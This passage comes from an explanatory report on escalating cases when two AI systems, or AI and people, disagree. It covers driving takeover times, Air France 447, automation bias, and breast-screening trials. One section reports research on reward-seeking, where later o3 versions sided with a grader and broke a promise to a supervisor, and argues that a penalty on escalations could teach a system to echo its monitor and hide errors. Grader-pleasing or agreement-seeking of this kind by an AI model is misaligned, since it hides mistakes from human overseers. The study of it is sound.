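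The check also needs pairs of statements where exactly one is true. Such pairs are easy to write for a comparison of two numbers, but it is much less clear what the opposite of a 300-line code change would be. If a program generates the pairs and sometimes makes both statements true or both false, a contradiction no longer proves an error.

Another approach is to predict which cases of agreement are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activity of both models, using claims that both had accepted. On new claims from the same dataset, its average AUROC was 0.82 with the better kind of probe. On datasets not seen in training, the average was between 0.64 and 0.66.

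The detector usually helps a reviewer with limited time less on unfamiliar datasets. Within a familiar dataset, 31% to 48% of the top tenth of claims on the detector's list were shared errors, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. On an unfamiliar test of common misconceptions, the figures were 40% and 36%. For some pairs of models, the detector did worse than chance and would have directed the reviewer away from the errors.

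The detector did no better with the activity of both models than with that of the better model alone. A probe trained only to tell true claims from false ones scored higher, at 0.90. So a team with enough labelled examples from its own work might do better to build a more accurate second signal than a detector of shared errors.

The researchers ranked agreed claims without labelled examples of shared errors, using how close the less certain probe was to changing its verdict. This score reached 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the kind of probe, and beat the detectors trained on other datasets. In the least certain tenth of agreed claims, 23% were shared errors, against 10% overall. Auditors could use part of their time to check the least certain claims and the rest to check a random sample, which they still need for an unbiased estimate and to find errors that both models make with confidence.

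All of these methods except the contradiction check on written answers require access to a model's internal activity, which most customers don't have.

### When training rewards agreement

Two signals can also come to share more mistakes over time if a company trains the primary system to avoid escalations. Human reviews cost money, so a developer might subtract a small penalty for each escalation from the score the system learns to maximise. The system can then avoid the penalty by matching the second signal's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

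The invented 1,000 cases show how much harm this could do. Suppose each case has only two possible answers and the primary system learns to match the second signal every time. Escalations fall from 100 to zero. The 30 errors that the second signal disputed disappear, but the 70 correct decisions it disputed become errors, and the 20 shared errors remain. Errors rise from 50 to 90, and none of them reaches a person. Before the change, a perfect reviewer of the escalated cases would have left only 20 errors uncorrected. A manager who tracked only the number of escalations would see a great improvement.

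A penalty doesn't always have this effect. If the second signal is more accurate than the primary system, learning to match it brings the primary system closer to the right answers, although the two will share every error that remains. The primary system can copy mistakes only if they follow a pattern it can learn. And if the developer knows the right answers to the training cases and penalizes errors more heavily than escalations, the primary system scores worse by matching a wrong answer than by escalating. The danger is greatest where nobody knows the right answer and the absence of a dispute counts as success.

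The nearest evidence comes from research on whether models try to please their grader, the automated process that scores their work in training. Pleasing the grader usually leads to the same behaviour as doing what users or developers want, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, made the two conflict. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded a particular coding style and users who preferred the alternative. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy then tended to write in the style that its grader supposedly rewarded, the model was following the grader.

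The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and the company's leaders, or between either group and European law, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described.

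In another test, the model could complete its task only by breaking an explicit promise it had made to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a model in use as a kind of grader. So if a second signal's verdicts affect a model's reward, the model might come to treat agreement with that signal as the goal. But the experiments included no second signal and no penalty for escalation, so they don't show that this happens. The strength of the trend varied between the coding tests, and the results come from an older model without the safety training that developers normally add before release.

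A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether a penalty for escalation teaches a model agreement instead of accuracy. Researchers could train one copy of the model with the penalty and a second without it, then compare both with the second signal on cases that have known answers. If the penalty teaches agreement, the first copy will be wrong more often than the second in cases where the second signal is wrong, even if it makes fewer errors overall. None of the studies described here has run this test.

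A team can create a similar pressure without training anything, by trying several second signals and keeping the one that raises the fewest false alarms. That signal may be the most accurate, or it may be the one that most resembles the primary system. False alarms alone can't distinguish the two, so the team should also compare how many known errors each candidate exposes. Likewise, if escalations fall after an update to either system, the team should audit the cases where the two agree and confirm that shared errors haven't risen before treating the fall as an improvement.

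## What happens when a case reaches a person?

A person who receives an escalated case may have to take control before something goes wrong, which in a car or an aircraft has to happen within seconds. Or they may have to judge which of two answers is right, which depends less on speed than on having the right information. The crew of Air France Flight 447 had to do both at once.

### Taking control

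Most measurements of how fast people take control come from driving simulators, in which a car drives itself until an alarm or a hazard requires the driver to step in. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 90 metres in that time.

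Drivers' average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across test conditions, but the longest times don't mean that drivers couldn't have acted sooner. In the slowest test, they had a 60-second countdown and used part of it. In experiments that compared a long time limit with a short one, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time.

Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to drivers' takeover time. Drivers were a second faster on their second takeover in an experiment than on their first. The average therefore understates takeover time for a reliable system, whose operator may go months between takeovers and respond to each almost as if it were the first.

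Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020) acknowledge this limitation of their own analysis in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, and add that it covered how quickly people took over but not how well they drove afterwards.

Driving well takes much longer. In one simulator experiment, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane, in which time a car at 120 km/h travels more than a kilometre. On real roads, drivers' attention to the road ahead can take at least 15 seconds to return to normal. Another simulator experiment, with only 16 people, compared 5 seconds' notice with 50. With the longer notice, drivers seemed to control their speed better and understand the traffic better over the following minute.

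In their Autopilot experiment, Fridman and colleagues counted a warning as correct if it came at most five seconds before a disengagement. Going by these results, five seconds is usually enough to grab the wheel but not to drive normally again.

### Air France Flight 447

BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) uses data from the flight recorders to reconstruct an Airbus A330's flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, and the captain had just gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit.

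At 2:10:05, the airspeed readings stopped agreeing, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. A stall warning sounded briefly. The other copilot said "we've lost the speeds", read out messages from the display, and told his colleague several times to descend. Neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The nose came down somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing and losing speed.

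The speed on the left-hand display was correct again after 29 seconds. At 2:10:51, 46 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. To recover, the pilot needed to lower the nose, but he applied full thrust and kept pulling up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet before it started to fall.

When the captain came back at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was dropping at some 10,000 feet a minute. The stall warning stopped at around the same time, after 54 seconds, although the stall was getting worse. It stopped because the measured speeds had fallen below 60 knots, where the software treated the angle of the wings to the air as unknown. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response to a stall, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he seems to have reacted by pulling up. The aircraft hit the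 sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The handover happened because the computers detected a disagreement between instruments, but the display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The Transavia crew described at the start did get a message about the mismatch, and they could tell from a third instrument which display was wrong. On Flight 447, a third instrument would not have helped at first, because the standby speed was wrong too. But a plain message about the disagreement might have led the copilots to the right procedure.

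BEA doesn't treat the crew's failure as unique to them. Crews in earlier incidents of the same kind had also failed to carry out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and had often taken stall warnings for false alarms. The copilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but not at high altitude or with the many messages they received that night.

The captain's position is the closest to that of an operator who receives an escalated case. He was the most senior person on board but had seen none of what led up to the problem. He would have had to question the copilots to understand it, and there was no time. Alerting an expert is of little use if the expert then has to reconstruct the last minute and a half.

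### What should happen during the wait?

The delay matters much less if the system can do something safe until the person is ready. Its options are roughly to stop, hold a steady state, or act in a way that someone can undo.

Stopping works for a coding agent that is about to delete a folder, because the folder will still be there in an hour. It works less well on a public road, as when Waymo's cars stopped during the San Francisco power cut. Undoing an action works when somebody can restore a file from a saved copy or unblock a bank card, but not after private data has leaked.

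The crew of Flight 447 was supposed to hold the aircraft steady. The procedure called for a set nose angle and thrust, which would have kept the aircraft flying safely without any airspeed reading. If the crew had done nothing, the aircraft could eventually have stalled in that control mode, because the engines happened to be producing less thrust than level flight required. The safe default therefore depended on a surprised crew knowing the right settings and applying them. Boeing's revised 737 MAX software, by contrast, switches off the disputed function automatically.

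Some tasks have no safe default, because stopping and continuing are both dangerous and nobody can reverse the result. An operator who needs 40 seconds before they can help can't prevent a failure that takes 10. The designer then has to warn the operator earlier, which causes more false alarms, or keep the system out of situations where it might need help that quickly.

### Why people side with the machine

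When operators have time to think, the difficulty is judging the dispute themselves instead of deferring to one side. Automation bias makes people more likely to side with the machine, but doing so can also be a reasonable bet. In the invented example of 1,000 cases, an operator who always backed the primary system would be right in 70 of the 100 disputes without reading any of them, but would let through all 30 errors that the second signal had flagged.

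There are social reasons too. In *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) discuss how a doctor who overrules a diagnostic AI and turns out to be wrong has to explain the decision, and may feel that the burden of proof has shifted onto them even before anyone knows the answer. They expect some doctors to avoid riskier diagnoses, such as rare diseases. They expect others to "let the machine go first" and then agree with it, so no dispute arises and a doctor who was supposed to provide a second signal no longer does.

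Showing people the AI's answer first also invites anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The obvious remedy is to have people decide before seeing it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two similar measures in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people who had to choose ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice first, while others had to wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. Together, these groups accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions than people who saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, which could discourage companies from selling them.

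Deciding before seeing the AI's advice has a drawback, though. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional answer beforehand were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They seem to have anchored on their own first answer instead of the AI's.

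For escalated cases, this suggests that the operator should see the evidence first, then both answers in random order, without being told which came from the primary system. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in these two experiments had to settle a dispute between two machines. It also won't work where the operator can tell the source from the answer itself, as with a steering angle on a dashboard.

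### Letting the two systems talk first

Another way to help the judge is to narrow the dispute before the judge sees it. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to settle their differences and compared this approach with debate, an older proposal in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Debate rewards whichever model persuades the judge, even if that model is wrong.

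The researchers gave difficult multiple-choice questions, many of them at graduate level, to two pairs of strong models, which they call consultants. They kept 620 questions on which the two consultants disagreed and one of them was right. The consultants then had up to five turns. In each turn, both of them did the following:

1. Read the other's argument and identify the crux, the particular premise or step on which the two answers depend.
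2. Reconsider how likely each answer is to be right.
3. Keep its own answer or adopt the other's, and give its reasons.

The exchange ended as soon as the two agreed. A much weaker model then read the transcript and chose the final answer. No people took part as judges. On average, the results were as follows:

| What the judge had to go on | Judge's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Only the question | 19.6% |
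| A debate between fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two independent answers with arguments | 57.0% |
| An attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

Resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, consultants and questions. But a judge who always adopted the stronger consultant's answer would have been right 64.6% of the time. That comparison is a little unfair, because someone would have to know beforehand which consultant was stronger. Jiang and colleagues also repeated the test on a smaller set of questions, chosen so that each consultant had started out right about half the time, which means always following one of them would score about 50%. The twelve published results average about 59% for resolution and about 42% for debate, so the discussion seems to bring out something useful.

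The benefit varied widely between the pairs. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, resolution averaged 67.6%, well above the 54.6% for independent answers. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it averaged 56.5%, slightly below the 59.3% for independent answers. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate than with resolution, perhaps because they could follow the arguments themselves.

It is doubtful that the judge added much. The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases on every set of questions, and in the cases that Jiang and colleagues counted, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The accuracy therefore came almost entirely from the consultants. Most of the remaining errors were "agreement traps", in which one consultant persuaded the other to abandon the correct answer.

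This is a serious drawback for disagreement-based escalation, because a dispute that would have alerted the operator becomes a shared error, with a transcript that makes the wrong answer look well considered. The method is safer for preparing a case than for closing it. The operator could see both original answers and the crux of the dispute, and learn which system changed its answer and why, even when the two now agree.

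The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because one of the two original answers was always right, whereas in the ImageNet experiment both networks were wrong in about two fifths of the disputes. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the consultants are honestly trying to find the answer. They don't claim that the method would work with a model that was trying to mislead.

### When there is no right answer

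Some disputes have no correct answer. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton gives the example of a loan applicant with little credit history. A banker might refuse the loan, while an AI system that also looks at payments between friends might approve it. If the bank refuses, nobody will learn whether the applicant would have repaid. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't settle the dispute, because the decision also depends on how much risk the bank wants to take to gain customers.

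Debevoise & Plimpton object to rules that treat every disagreement as a machine error for a human to correct. They propose choosing in advance who prevails, according to the kind of decision:

| Arrangement | Example | When it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The machine ranks, a person selects | Choosing whom to interview for a job | The final choice involves things that are hard to measure |
| The machine acts, a person can reverse it | Blocking a bank card after a suspicious purchase | Delay is costly and reversal is easy |
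| The machine prevails | Stopping a truck whose driver has fallen asleep | The person may be impaired, and a needless stop does little harm |
| Either can trigger the action | Sending a suspicious mole for a biopsy | A miss is much worse than a false alarm |
| Each checks the other, and a clear conflict leads to another review | Deciding which documents a law firm may withhold from the other side | Both kinds of mistake are expensive |

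The biopsy example shows why the best rule may make more mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 moles are cancerous, and a doctor and a machine each judge 90% of both the cancerous and the harmless ones correctly. If the doctor always decides, she misses 5 cancers and orders 95 needless biopsies. If either can order a biopsy, and their errors are unrelated, they miss only half a cancer on average but order about 180 needless biopsies. Total errors rise from 100 to about 181, but most patients would still prefer the second rule.

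Kempt and colleagues argue that the doctor should keep the final say because someone has to answer for the decision and a machine can't. Their argument doesn't depend on the doctor being more accurate. They call the doctor's right to overrule the system, even mistakenly, the "prerogative to be wrong". But rejecting a reasonable diagnosis without giving reasons would be as bad as dismissing a colleague's second opinion. To give those reasons, the doctor needs to be able to see what the system's diagnosis is based on.

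The two positions conflict less than they appear to. A hospital can adopt the rule that either party may order a biopsy, and the people who adopted it can answer for the results. Kempt and colleagues' argument does rule out an arrangement in which no identifiable person chose the rule or can change it. Where a dispute is really about values, as with the loan, there is good reason to settle it once, in a policy, instead of leaving it to whichever operator receives the case. Otherwise, two applicants with the same history could get different answers because one banker was more cautious than the other.

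### Who takes the blame?

The person who makes the final decision usually gets the blame when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that this can be unjust. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, Elish wrote, the nearest human operator in an automated system may absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

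One of Elish's main cases is Flight 447. The pilots made the fatal inputs, and they could have prevented the crash by lowering the nose in time. But Elish questions how much anyone could reasonably expect of them after years in which automation had done most of the flying and they had rarely used their manual skills. BEA's findings support this view by listing training, the confusing display and the design of the stall warning alongside the crew's actions.

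Approval prompts raise the same question. If an agent deletes a company's database after its user clicked "approve", the log will show that a human authorised it. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so the click is weak evidence that the user understood the risk. Kempt and colleagues argue that a person can be responsible for an outcome, meaning they have to answer for it and put it right, without deserving blame for it.

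### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices, but generally not an ordinary coding agent. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, which in effect requires a safe default. The article names automation bias as something overseers should remain aware of. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

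The law requires that a person be able to overrule the system, but not that the human view prevail in every dispute. It is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. Amendments in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

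Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, doubts that rules of this kind work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as telling good algorithmic advice from bad. Green also argued that because the policies are supposed to provide a human safeguard, they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and that their proposed form of oversight works, before the public gets a say on whether to adopt it.

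Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it already accounts for the first objection, since it mentions automation bias and puts duties on the designer as well as the overseer. This answers Green only in part, because making people aware of a bias does not necessarily remove it.

A better reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists others, including justifying a decision and respecting the dignity of the person it affects. Someone who has lost a benefit may want to put their case to a person even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This reply supports a right to a hearing, but it doesn't show that the overseer makes the system safe, and Green's second objection is that governments confuse the two.

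For routine decisions, an agency can get proof that oversight works before anyone uses the system, without much difficulty. It can add known errors to a trial run, give the cases to the staff who will do the job, and count how many errors they catch. Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts worked in much the same way, and that form of oversight would have failed Green's test.

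## Does it work in breast cancer screening?

Breast screening programmes used disagreement between two readers to identify doubtful cases long before AI could read X-rays, and years of follow-up show which decisions were wrong. Since 2021, researchers in several countries have tested AI programs as part of this process on hundreds of thousands of women. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), some clinics in the United States and Hungary and the Danish capital region's screening programme already use AI.

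### How double reading works

A screening mammogram usually consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast. In many European programmes, two trained readers check the images for anything suspicious. If neither finds anything, the woman receives a normal result. If only one does, the case goes to a further discussion, called arbitration in Britain and a consensus discussion or conference in Sweden and Germany. Two or more readers then decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, such as an ultrasound scan and, if suspicion remains, a biopsy.

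In Sweden and Germany, scans that both readers find suspicious also go to discussion. In the UK, each centre chooses whether to arbitrate only disputes or every suggested recall. The two readings aren't always independent, because at some centres the second reader can see what the first decided.

Screening finds cancer in roughly 5 to 8 of every 1,000 women, and people miss targets more often when they are this rare. Even with two readers, the German programme found only 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026). Interval cancers are those found between one screening and the next. Some were too small to see at the scan, and readers overlooked others. Health services record these cancers, so researchers can study the cases in which both readers were wrong. Most users of disagreement-based escalation never see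 such cases.

In the studies below, at least one radiologist still read every scan, so the radiologists and the AI program checked each other. The studies are good tests of whether disagreement selects the right cases, but not of whether people can supervise an AI system that works alone.

### AI as an independent reader

In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, every scan had three readers: two radiologists and an AI program from the company Lunit. None of them knew the others' verdicts. If any of the three found a scan suspicious, two radiologists discussed it, with all the AI program's scores and markings in front of them. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, used the results for 55,581 women to compare different combinations of readers:

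| Readers | Cases sent to discussion | Women recalled | Cancers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI program led to 21% more discussions, but there were slightly fewer recalls and 11 more cancers were found. If a discussion takes as much time as five readings, the change would also cut the total workload by about 39%.

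The AI program and the pair of radiologists mostly found the same cancers. The totals imply that both found 227, the radiologists alone found 23, and the program alone found 19. The program's value as a second signal therefore came from a small group of cases.

As the row for AI alone shows, adding one radiologist's reading to the program's found 15 more cancers, but it also led to 695 more recalls and took more than 55,000 readings, or about 3,700 for each extra cancer. Many people would still consider the radiologist's reading worthwhile, and two radiologists would have to discuss the program's suspicious cases in any event.

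These comparisons are less reliable than they look because each case was discussed only once, by radiologists who knew the verdicts of all three readers, including the one that a given row of the table leaves out. A hospital that replaced a radiologist with AI would not have that radiologist's opinion to help it dismiss the AI's false alarms.

### Why it mattered who raised the alarm

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later analysis of the same trial by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, covered 54,991 women and followed cases according to who had found them suspicious.

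| Who found the scan suspicious | Cases | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Both radiologists, but not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The radiologists in the discussion were about three times as likely to recall a woman when a colleague had flagged her as when only the AI program had. But the few women they recalled after only the program flagged them were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those recalled because of a colleague's suspicion. The radiologists seem to have required much stronger evidence when only the program had flagged a woman. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing made the radiologists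 more likely to dismiss the case.

The radiologists presumably recalled the most suspicious cases, so fewer than 22% of the other 1,800 women would have had cancer. Nobody examined those women further at the time, so the trial can't show how many cancers the discussions missed. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers planned to look for interval cancers among them once enough time had passed.

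The table also shows that when both radiologists were suspicious and the AI program was not, only 9 of the 360 women recalled had cancer. Hospitals could use this kind of disagreement to spare healthy women a recall, but recalling none of these 360 women would have missed the nine cancers.

### An alert after the radiologist has decided

PRAIM, a study at 12 German screening sites, used disagreement at an earlier stage. A radiologist first read the scan. If the radiologist called it normal but software from the company Vara found it highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. The radiologist judged the scan before seeing the alert, which limits anchoring on the software's answer. The software also labelled more than half of all scans "normal" in the radiologists' work list.

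Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report what happened to the alerts among 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read with the software:

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Scans the software found highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Alerts shown, because the radiologist had called the scan normal | 2,233 |
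| Alerts the radiologist accepted | 1,077 |
| Women recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Cancers found | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts. About one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, and these 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed them, which assumes that the other radiologist would also have called each of these scans normal.

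The yield per alert was much higher than in Stockholm, where only 1% of the cases flagged by AI alone led to a diagnosis. One reason is that Vara's software had a stricter threshold, labelling 1.5% of scans highly suspicious, whereas Lunit's flagged 5.7% as suspicious. The groups also differ, because a case counted as "AI only" in Stockholm after two radiologists had passed it, while a German alert could appear after only one had. Still, radiologists saw an alert for fewer than one woman in a hundred. Their median reading time was 99 seconds for scans the software labelled highly suspicious, compared with 16 seconds for those it labelled normal.

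It is unknown whether the radiologists were right to reject the 1,156 alerts or dismissed cancers that appeared later. Eisemann and colleagues planned to find out after following the women for two to three years.

The researchers estimate that reading with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, while the recall rate stayed about the same. This estimate needs some caution because the study didn't assign scans to the two groups at random. Radiologists could see the "normal" labels before choosing which software to use, and some read the scans labelled normal with Vara's software and the other scans with their usual program. This left more cancers in the group without AI. Before the researchers corrected for the imbalance, the rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, so the correction accounts for more than half of the reported difference. Correcting in that direction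 makes sense, and various checks supported the result, but a randomised trial wouldn't have needed the correction.

More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have become dangerous, and treating them does harm without benefit. Counting the cancers found can therefore overstate how much a second signal helps patients.

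### AI as the second reader in the UK

British researchers published two large studies of a Google program in March 2026. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the program on old scans of 115,973 women and compared its results with those of the original readers. They estimated that using it as the second reader would find 17.7% more cancers at centres that arbitrate every suggested recall. But this estimate is for the stage before arbitration, so it counts a cancer as found if either reader flagged the scan.

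Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what arbitrators would do. They took scans of 50,000 women from two London centres and excluded those the program couldn't process, which left 45,602. They paired the original first reader with the original second reader in one set of cases and with AI in the other. Working in pairs, 22 readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases. Their decisions didn't affect patients, and the researchers knew which women had developed cancer within 39 months.

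Using AI as the second reader produced little of the expected gain. Screening found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.6 with two human readers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The recall rate was 3.9% instead of 4.2%. AI was therefore about as good as the second human reader it replaced, but it didn't lead to earlier diagnosis.

The percentages that Warren and colleagues report imply roughly these counts for the pairing with AI:

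| When doctors found the cancer | Neither reader suspicious | Suspicious, but arbitrators dismissed it | Recalled | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the original screening | 3 | 24 | 325 | 352 |
| Between screenings | 92 | 32 | 12 | 136 |
| At the next screening | 155 | 61 | 19 | 235 |
| Total | 250 | 117 | 356 | 723 |

About two thirds of the cancers that this arrangement missed never caused a dispute, because the radiologist and the program both classified the scan as normal. Many of these tumours may not have been visible, or may not have existed, when the scan was taken, up to three years before they were discovered. For the patient these are still shared errors, but no reader could have caught all of them.

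The arbitrators dismissed the remaining third. In 93 of these 117 cases, the program had correctly identified a woman with cancer, and 80 of those cancers were found only between screenings or at the next one. In these cases, AI might have led to an earlier diagnosis.

Researchers knew the exact position of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the program had marked the wrong place, so it would be unfair to conclude that the arbitrators simply ignored it. An arbitrator who saw nothing there was right about the marked area, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere. In another 20 cases, the program marked the cancer along with harmless areas. It marked only the cancer in 24 cases, and one of several cancers in the remaining four.

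Arbitrators could also compare the scan with earlier ones, which the program didn't use. Earlier scans existed for about three quarters of the 93 cases. If a suspicious patch had looked the same three years before, an arbitrator might reasonably have considered it harmless.

Arbitrators also saw far more false alarms than cancers. The program recommended recalling 3,124 women who did not have cancer, and arbitrators correctly overruled it in 2,307 cases (74%). For every cancer they wrongly dismissed, they spared about 25 healthy women a recall. Warren and colleagues suggest showing the program's confidence in each marking, letting it use earlier images, and telling readers afterwards which of its warnings proved right. These changes would give arbitrators better grounds for deciding when to trust the program.

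Another option when radiologists and AI disagree about an image is to take a different kind of image. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial that did this for women with normal mammograms whom an AI program rated as high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among women who had an extra MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't. An MRI scan can show tumours that an X-ray doesn't, so its result doesn't depend on whether a radiologist trusts the AI program. However, many hospitals don't have the scanners and staff to spare.

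### More disputes and a drifting threshold

Using AI as the second reader moved some of the work from reading to arbitration. The increase depended heavily on each centre's rules:

| | Centre that arbitrates only disputes | Centre that arbitrates every suggested recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arbitrations with two human readers | 891 | 2,558 |
| Arbitrations with one human reader and AI | 2,158 | 3,125 |
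| Change in arbitrations | +142% | +22% |
| Estimated change in total reading time | −36% | −44% |

The time savings are large even on Warren and colleagues' assumption that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. But a centre can't always use the saved time for arbitration. Some centres use radiographers for ordinary reading but not for arbitration, so the time saved may be that of radiographers, who can't take on the extra arbitrations.

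Setting the threshold was also harder on incoming scans than on old ones. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's program in the background at 12 London sites, without affecting care, using thresholds based on scans from 2016. The program flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds, and the program's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Newer X-ray machines and changes in the readers and patients contributed to the problem. If the program had been in clinical use, arbitrators would have faced a sudden surge in disputes without any sudden change in the women's health.

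A Scottish study, GEMINI, used a different program as an extra check after two human readers had finished. The study included 10,889 women, according to Pulse+IT, and the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reports a 10.4% increase in cancers found. At the detection rate in Kelly and colleagues' study, that would be about nine more cancers, too few to measure the benefit precisely.

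*AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a new, larger trial that is testing whether software can replace the second human reader, with 700,000 women at 30 sites. Unlike the London studies, this trial is prospective, so its arbitrators' decisions will affect the women's care.

### MASAI chose readers by risk

MASAI, the best-known trial of AI in breast screening, tested routing by risk rather than escalation based on disagreement. Its AI program gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 before any radiologist read it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) explains that scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The score determined the number of readers before there could be any disagreement.

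The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading, then counted interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That is 12% fewer with AI, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not much worse than double reading. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. In both groups, 98.5% of women without breast cancer were not recalled.

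*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that radiologists did 44% less reading with AI.

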